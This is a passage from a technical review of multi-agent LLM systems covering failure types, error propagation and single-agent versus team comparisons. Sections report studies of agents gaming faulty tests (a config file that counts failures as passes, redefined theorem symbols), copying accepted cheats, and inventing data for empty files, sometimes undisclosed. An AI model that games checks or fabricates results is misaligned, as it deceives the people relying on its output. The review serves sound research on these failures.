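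| Group | Examples | Share of failures, earlier version | Share, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps, not noticing that the task is finished | 42% | 44% |
| Coordination | Withholding information, guessing instead of asking | 37% | 32% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, skipping or botching a check | 21% | 24% |

Verification failures include incorrect checks (9.1% of all failures), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) and stopping too early (6.2%). Many validators did only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled, although their prompts asked for thorough ones. In one case, a team of agents in the ChatDev framework wrote a chess program that passed review but didn't follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal to ChatDev, its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage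 points.

The 24% probably understates how much verification matters. If an agent guesses a date and the error reaches the final answer, the guess counts as a coordination failure, even though a good validator would have caught it. The runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may fail in different proportions.

Later papers have found the list useful but incomplete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. That failure fits the list's verification group well, but another case in the paper, in which agents settled on a midpoint, fits no single type. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the list mainly covers design faults and proposes silent failures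 as a separate class. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more detailed list of communication failures. This newer list draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same behaviour does no harm.

### When an error grows

A list of failure types doesn't show how far an error will travel. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. An agent that relies on it drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. An agent that doesn't may pick it up from any agent whose messages it reads, each of which passes it on with probability β:

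sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over the agents j that agent i reads. While few agents hold the error, it grows if

βρ > δ

Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads k others, ρ is k, so it is 3 for four agents that all read one another. For a hub with three spokes, ρ is √3, or about 1.73. An error at the hub reaches three spokes in one round, and all three can pass it back in the next, so the error grows by a factor of three every two rounds, or √3 per round.

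Suppose β is 0.15 and δ is 0.3. Among the four fully connected agents, βρ is 0.45, so the error at first grows by about 15% per round. According to the formula, it levels off when each agent has about a 30% chance of holding it. In the hub with three spokes, βρ is 0.26, so the error shrinks by about 4% per round until it dies out.

The rule doesn't help with a strictly one-way chain, such as the simplest form of the revenue pipeline. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts no growth, but an error by the first agent can still reach every later one.

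#### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They then chose the β and δ that best fit each curve.

| Network | Passing rate (β) | Correction rate (δ) | Agents holding the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and spokes | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
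| Layers with links between neighbours | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| All connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely. But with correction rates this close to zero, an error will grow in almost any network with a loop, so these runs barely test whether the threshold is right. In five of the six frameworks, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up infected.

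Ordinary mistakes may spread less easily than the false notice, which was in an agent's instructions, where agents have good reason to trust what they read. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted plain false claims as messages, the claims reached the final result in at most 12% of runs for every reported combination of framework and task except one, where the rate was 47%. When they presented the claims as company policy or in similar terms, the rate rose to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth.

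How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In LangGraph, a framework with a hub, the false notice infected every agent when it started with the supervisor but only 9.7% of them when it started with a worker. A developer who can check only some messages should check the supervisor's first.

#### Checking the messages

Xie and colleagues tested a countermeasure, a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence. If a claim neither follows from the record nor contradicts it, the developer can set the program to forward it with a warning, check it only if it comes from an influential agent, or always check it against outside evidence.

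The program kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs under every setting. In the revenue pipeline, it would send back a claim that full-year revenue was $866 million if the record already contained the correct figure of $870 million. But if a false claim gets into the record, later messages that repeat the claim will pass without another check.

### How cheating spreads

An agent can also pass a check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how this spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the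 task was impossible.

In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds and could read a shared record of one another's programs. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, one of which was faulty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

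That gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, so a team in which one agent has already cheated is likely to be working on a problem that tempts the rest. Vaid dealt with this in another experiment by planting the cheats:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
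| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and a single example produced most of it. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone whose instructions included that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions did not.

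#### Why rejecting a cheat isn't enough

Rejecting a cheat gave only weak protection against its spread. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated.

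A likely reason is that the record shows agents how to cheat, even if the cheats are labeled. An agent whose correct program keeps failing can read a program that passes. An orchestrator that keeps rejected work where other agents can see it may therefore spread the cheating method. A retry that starts from the original inputs keeps the agent from seeing that work, although Vaid hasn't tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

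Warnings worked well if they came before the record labelled a cheat as accepted. When the record showed a cheat without a label, an honest agent's chat message naming the faulty test cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the label was there, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Cheating also carried over from one problem to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, although the record for the second problem was empty. Without the earlier cheat, they cheated on 32%. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new session removed most of the difference.

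#### Larger networks

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the previous programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

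The comparison of 44% with 2% has the same weakness as the one from the smaller teams, because only the first cheater was planted. Cheating clearly depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in these networks.

None of these problems could be passed honestly, which makes copying a cheat unusually attractive. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used problems that agents could solve. They trained small open models until the models cheated, then gave those models' programs to other models as examples. In chains where each agent learned from the one before, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating. On hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and it grew in some.

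The models most prone to copying also differed from Vaid's. When given ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The trick in these examples was a settings file that made failed tests count as passed. Such a file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, so some agents may not have recognised it as cheating. A cruder trick, which ended the test program early, spread much less, with a rate of 19% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that resists one kind of cheat may therefore copy another.

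Hu and colleagues also found that orchestrators could come to prefer the cheating agents when assigning tasks. Code review reduced the number of cheats in the final output, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

#### Cases outside these experiments

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true without changing its text. The proof checker verified the reasoning, but nothing checked what the theorem now meant. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

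How much agents influence one another is harder to judge from an incident than from an experiment. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board, and points out that they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. So the board may have given them new methods without making them any more willing to cheat.

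### Invention under pressure to pass

A loop that retries until a result passes can produce invented data even if no agent learns anything from another. Suppose the annual report is unavailable, and the extraction worker says so in 90% of attempts but makes up a full-year revenue figure in the other 10%. If the validator rejects every record without a figure and accepts any plausible figure, the chance that an invented figure gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With unlimited retries it is 100%, because the loop discards every honest answer until the worker invents a figure. No attempt can supply the right figure, so every figure the validator accepts is wrong and the precision ceiling is zero.

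Zhou's paper on the astrophysics pipeline cites a finding that agents invented data in 55.6% of runs with insufficient data. The figure comes from *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which tested single agents on seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three tasks asked for a report based on a data file that was empty or nearly empty. In one run, the file contained column headings but no data. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that didn't exist.

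Each model attempted each task three times under two sets of instructions. One set forbade the agent to stop, ask questions or report failure, and the other left out this rule.

| Instructions | Runs with invented data | Runs with invented data that the agent didn't disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Must finish | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 13 of 63 (20.6%) |
| No pressure to finish | 35 of 63 (55.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

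The 55.6% is therefore the rate without explicit pressure. Pressure made agents hide invented data more often but hardly changed how often they invented it. The numbers are also less precise than they would be from 63 independent runs, because a model nearly always made the same choice each time it repeated a task, so the sample is effectively 21 combinations of model and task. Yang and colleagues write that every model invented data in all three tasks, which contradicts these counts.

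Disclosure is less useful in a pipeline than in a report read by a person. An extraction worker may note that it estimated the annual revenue, but if the next worker receives only the number, the warning is lost. The pipeline needs a way to pass on "not available" as a result, and a validator that accepts it when it is true. Zhou tells the agents that they won't be penalized for declaring a failure, and lets a run end that way. The experiment suggests that such instructions mainly improve honesty about invented data, so a pipeline also needs a check that traces each number to its source.

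### Group size and bias

Agents sometimes need to agree on an answer even when there is no single right one, such as whether to use calendar quarters or a company's fiscal quarters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (PNAS, August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied how groups make such choices. In their game, two agents at a time each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its recent rounds, and the game continues until the whole group uses the same word. The word pairs, such as "her" and "his", tend to reveal social biases.

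In groups of 24, interaction could magnify the agents' initial preferences, reverse them, or create a preference where single agents had been neutral. Testing one agent would not have predicted whether a group settled on "her" or "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies between the two words, yet groups of Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his".

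Larger groups were more predictable. With one pair of words, GPT-4o groups chose the same word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama agents reversed one of their preferences, but only in groups of six or more.

A majority vote also magnifies whatever its members already favour, but in the study by Flint and colleagues, the group could settle on an option its members had initially disliked. They simulated the larger groups from the models' measured probabilities, without calling the models for each move, and every group consisted of copies of one model. Mixed teams doing real work may behave differently.

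*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports related results for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority's influence was the same or slightly stronger, and the agents' own bias tended to be weaker. A developer who tests a small team and then adds agents should therefore repeat the test at the larger size.

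## Do multi-agent pipelines beat a single agent with the same tools and budget?

A team of agents can divide up the work and catch one another's mistakes, but each handoff can lose information or pass on an error. A single agent has no handoffs and can use the same computing budget for longer reasoning or more attempts. Studies comparing the two have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they used different tasks and budgets.

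### Gains and losses on six kinds of task

The broadest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. Besides a single agent, they tried four kinds of team with the same prompts and tools:

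- **Independent:** agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator assigns work to the agents and reviews what they return.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate one another.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

The table shows the relative change in success rate for two of these designs. For example, the centralized team's rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis appears as +80.8%.

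| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, but the standard deviation was 37.5%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

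The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), compares records from the two extremes. To answer a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company filings, and then one source after another, but its search was too narrow. In the centralized team, one agent covered the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. These parts hardly depend on one another, so the agents could work at the same time.

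The planning tasks don't divide this way. To build a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, put the blocks in place and craft the wall. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, but the agents still had to exchange messages about them. The revenue pipeline contains both kinds of work. Several agents can read the quarterly filings at once, but none can compute growth until all the figures have arrived.

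Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, but other figures in the preprint suggest that the teams used more. A single agent could take up to 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 in total. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralized teams 27.7. The centralized teams had almost the same overall success rate but about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

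Under the rule from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi described in the first section, the multi-agent systems' extra computation matters more for their gains than for their losses. The single agents did better at planning with less computation, so that result stands. The gain on financial analysis could come partly from the extra turns. To rule this out, someone would have to give a single agent the same number of turns.

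### The 17-fold "error amplification"

The preprint also reports that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by 4.4. The actual ratio of team to single-agent task errors was about 1.1 to 1.3. The amplification factors can't be ratios of task error rates. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would have less than twice their error rate.

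The larger figures come from an analysis of the text in the execution records and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They didn't help predict success on their own once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66), but they did in combination with the single agent's success rate. The better a single agent did, the more error amplification lowered a team's predicted success (p = 0.03).

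The independent teams are also a poor test of voting, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them or counting votes. Any agent's mistakes therefore went into the final result. A majority vote could have removed many of them.

### A threshold near 45%

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a system's success rate from the ability of its language model, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and several measures of coordination. According to this model, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On the software repair and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of 16 pairs of language model and benchmark (94%). In the published paper, they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

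That caution is justified because each of the 16 cases rests on only 20 tasks per design, which makes the measured success rates uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The main results also include exceptions. Decentralized teams gained 5.6% on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralized teams lost 19.2% on command-line tasks, where single agents were well below the threshold.

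The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than it looks. It depends on a model term for how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's success rate. That term was significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after Kim and colleagues accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate remained significant by itself, but that only shows that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents, which would be true even without a threshold.

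Chance can also produce a pattern like this. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45%, and the team scores exactly that on a sample of 20 tasks. The team will seem 10 points better if the single agent happens to score 35%, and 10 points worse if it scores 55%. Because each gain is calculated from the same noisy single-agent score it is compared with, teams will look more useful where single agents scored badly.

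The model explains only about 37% of the variation between systems in results it wasn't fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the coordination measures added very little.

It did better at choosing between designs, picking the best one in 87% of held-out cases. But it had been fitted to other results from the same benchmarks, so this doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of task. When Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), it always recommended the hybrid design, which was never the best.

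### Six published workflows against one agent

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding, reading and instruction-following. Every system used GPT-4.1, had access to the same tools and attempted the same 3,302 tasks three times.

| System | Average accuracy | Text used, relative to the single agent |
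|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 times |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 times |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 times |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 times |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 times |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 times |

Five of the six teams did worse than the single agent in every run, while the sixth, EvoAgent, did about three points better in every run. The systems had the same step limits each time they ran an agent, but they used different amounts of text. ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more text than the single agent and still did worse, which counts clearly against them. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as much as the single agent, so a smaller budget may explain some of their losses.

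EvoAgent used more text than the single agent overall, but it used less on the three benchmarks that account for most of its lead: a set of varied reasoning puzzles and two reading tests. Extra text therefore can't explain those gains, though better prompts might, because EvoAgent generates variations of its agents' instructions, whereas the single agent's were fixed.

The teams' strengths varied widely. ChatEval scored 85% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent, but only 4% on competition maths, compared with 49%.

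In one ChatEval run on grade-school maths, Fu and colleagues also compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer after discussion on 371 problems. The team replaced 36 correct answers with wrong ones and corrected 6 wrong answers. In at least one case, individual agents still had the correct answer after the discussion, but it never reached the final output. A system could avoid this kind of error by checking whether its final answer matches its agents' conclusions.

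The results were different on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches, file reading and other tools. Jarvis, which plans a task and then assigns the parts to separate agents, solved 46.7%, 15 tasks more than the single agent's 37.6%, and used 28% less text. Each system was run only once. When Fu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, also in a single run, all six teams, including Jarvis, did worse than the single agent. Jarvis's advantage may depend on the model, or it may be partly luck.

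### Equal budgets for reasoning

Tran and Kiela set the same limit on reasoning text for a single agent and five kinds of team. They tested them all on two sets of questions that require linking several facts, such as finding a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the average accuracy for the single agent and three of the five kinds of team.

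| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | Single agent | Steps split among agents | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens was too small for any system to reason usefully. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent did better on average than every team. At 10,000, the debating team and the team with a judge nearly matched the single agent, but the team that split the question into steps did not. The comparison favored the teams, because the single agent tended to use less of its token limit and the limit didn't count the prompts and messages that the teams had to read.

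Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason for these results. If one agent reads all the evidence and writes a summary for the next, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence did, and it may contain less. This is the data processing inequality from information theory. A single agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads should therefore do at least as well as any team that passes on summaries.

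Real models don't use everything they read equally well. Tran and Kiela tested how much this matters by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team that worked in steps did clearly better at 70%. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. None of the systems had tools, so the results don't cover teams whose members can each collect new evidence.

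Other studies found similar results when the single agent had a fair budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published comparisons, including those by Tran and Kiela and part of the one by Kim and colleagues. In 474 comparisons with a single model that could answer several times or had a matched resource, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average, and they were no more accurate in 74% of them. In 123 comparisons where teams beat a single agent's one attempt, the audit also had results for a single agent with several attempts. In 53 of those, the team was no longer ahead when the single agent had several attempts.

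Six of the nine studies in the audit were designed to test claims about teams sceptically. The nine aren't a random sample of the research, so their averages can't show how often teams help in general.

### When one agent has too much to read

Teams have a clearer advantage when the work would overload a single agent's context, the text it has to read at each step. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this as a trade-off. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context grows. A new agent starts with a short context but has to rely on the previous agent's summary, which may leave something out.

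Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The error rate starts at about 1% per transaction and rises to 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff to a new agent has about a 2% chance of causing a failure. From these illustrative numbers, it is possible to calculate how often a system would get the whole ledger right:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
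|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 16% |

On a short ledger, the two systems do almost equally well. On a long one, the handoffs cause far fewer errors than the growing context does. If the single agent's error rate didn't rise as its context grew, it would always do better, as in Tran and Kiela's argument.

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how one language model's error rate rose as its context grew and how much each handoff hurt performance, and predicted that a team of agents would start to beat a single agent at about 10 transactions. The team did better than the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. Anchan and Sen didn't test shorter ledgers, so the predicted crossover point is unconfirmed.

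In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York found a similar effect in medical tasks. They gave systems batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks, such as finding a research abstract, extracting a field from a discharge note or calculating a dose. The single agent received the whole batch at once. In the team, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool.

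When the number of tasks rose from five to 80, the team's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3% and the single agent's from 73.1% to 16.6%. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, fell from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent but only to 91.4% in a team. Some of the gap for Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B arose because many of their large single-agent batches returned no answer in the required format.

The experiment shows that giving an agent 80 unrelated tasks in one conversation is a bad idea, but a developer can avoid that without a team of agents. A simple program could run the same agent 80 times, with one task and an empty context each time. Klang and colleagues didn't test this. An analyst who wanted growth figures for 80 companies could likewise run the revenue pipeline once for each company.

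Separate contexts are less useful when the parts of a task depend on one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice between four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, plus two of the six that favoured the right one, so the team had to pool what its members knew. After a debate, the team chose correctly 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent with all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as much text. In 94% of cases, at least one agent on the team left out some of the criteria it had been given privately.

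This was a small model, but stronger agents also have trouble sharing work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. How the work is divided seems to matter a lot. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automated team frameworks usually did worse than a vote among several answers from one model. But on a task with a lot of context, a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

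### Separating checks from division of labour

A multi-agent team's result usually reflects several changes at once, so it doesn't show whether a validator helped. Of the five studies in the table, only *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) looked at what a separate critic contributed.

| Study | What the teams added | How the budgets compared |
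|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Division of labour, review and debate, in various combinations | Described as matched, but teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns |
| Fu and colleagues | Complete published workflows | Same step limits, but teams used 0.3 to 4.3 times as much text |
| Tran and Kiela | Division of labour, debate, or a judge that chose an answer | Same limit on reasoning text |
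| Klang and colleagues | A separate context for each task | Not matched; teams used far less text on large batches |
| Dylan and colleagues | A planner and a critic | Same number of calls to tune the prompts, but 1.8 times as many per task afterwards |

In the financial analysis tasks, independent teams had no review or debate and still gained 57%, so parallel work can produce a large gain without a validator. Centralized teams gained 80.8%, but their orchestrator both assigned the work and reviewed it, so the difference between the two gains doesn't measure the value of review alone.

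Dylan and colleagues built a team of a planner, an executor that chose the actions, and a critic that offered a one-line correction when the executor got stuck. All three ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic process tuned their prompts on text-based household tasks, using the same number of model calls as for a single agent. The team then solved 76.9% of 134 new tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. An analysis of each role attributed all the improvement from tuning to the executor. The tuning process had left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and their default versions added nothing measurable.

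This is evidence against that kind of critic. The critic used the same small model as the executor, received no outside evidence and couldn't reject a result, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a program that compares figures with a filing would help.

For a validator with outside evidence, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a rule much like the earlier one for revisions, where R is the chance of repairing a wrong answer and D the chance of breaking a right one. If a share p of the agents' answers are right, and the validator accepts correct changes at rate t and harmful ones at rate f, a round of discussion improves accuracy when

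(1 − p)Rt > pDf

Suppose 80% of answers are correct before discussion (p = 0.8), and a round of discussion corrects 20% of the wrong answers (R = 0.2) but spoils 10% of the correct ones (D = 0.1). Without a validator, the round corrects 4% of all answers and spoils 8%, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. If a validator accepts 90% of the corrections (t = 0.9) and 30% of the harmful changes (f = 0.3), the round corrects 3.6% of all answers and spoils 2.4%, so accuracy rises to 81.2%.

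But the same calculation applies to a single agent that revises its own answers, and a developer could give that agent the same validator. To separate the effect of using a team from the effect of the validator, an experiment would need four systems with equal budgets: a single agent and a team, each with and without the validator. Cemri and colleagues saw an improvement when they added a check to ChatDev, as described in the previous section, but they were comparing two versions of a team, so their result doesn't show whether a single agent would have gained as much.

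### Do better models need teams less?

Tests of newer models by Kim and colleagues only partly support the suggestion in their paper's title that capable models no longer benefit from working in teams. On web research, the best team design raised the success rate from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. All three models had the same score on the study's general index of ability, but the benefit was smallest for the model that did best alone on this task. Picking the best of four team designs afterwards probably exaggerates all three gains.

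Results are also mixed on whether weaker or stronger models gain more from working in a team. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, small and medium-sized models gained the most. The team design didn't reliably help with simple prompts alone, but it did when combined with clinical guidelines. On GAIA, by contrast, Jarvis helped GPT-4.1 but not Qwen3-32B, whose single agent was weaker. In the experiment by Tran and Kiela, teams did best with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With that model and the largest budget, three of the five team designs scored slightly higher than the single agent.

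These findings are consistent with each other if a team helps mainly by doing what a single agent can't, such as keeping track of a long context or searching several sources in the time allowed. Better models may remove some of these limits, but developers also give them longer tasks, which can bring the limits back.

Choosing a better model or better software can matter more than using a team of agents. Fu and colleagues' single agent solved 38% of the GAIA tasks with GPT-4.1 and 65% with GLM-5. A team they tested in Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, solved 67% with GPT-4.1 and used about a ninth as much text as their single agent. Claude Code had different tools and limits, so the gain might come from the software rather than the team.

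Most of these comparisons use models from 2025 or earlier. One exception is *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration*, which tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 on simulated decisions for a Mars rover, with 500 evaluations of each design per model. Its main finding is that a single agent uses less computation than a multi-agent design.

### What the extra computation costs

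In the ten-benchmark comparison, EvoAgent got 3.05 more tasks right per hundred than the single agent but used about 6,300 more tokens per task. That is about 207,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer, nearly seven times the roughly 31,000 tokens the single agent used for each of its right answers. The extra tokens could still be worthwhile if a mistake would have serious consequences.

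Some teams use far more computation. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of medical AI systems, describes a benchmark in which clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and took two to three times as long. They improved accuracy by 0.5% to 8.9%, but the improvements weren't statistically significant.

A team can also use fewer tokens than a single agent, because an agent usually rereads its whole context at every step. When Klang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini with 80 medical tasks in a batch, it used 3.9 million tokens as a single agent and 60,000 as a team. The team took about a third as long as the single agent on those batches, but three times as long on batches of five. Running one agent separately on each task would probably save most of those tokens without the overhead of an orchestrator.
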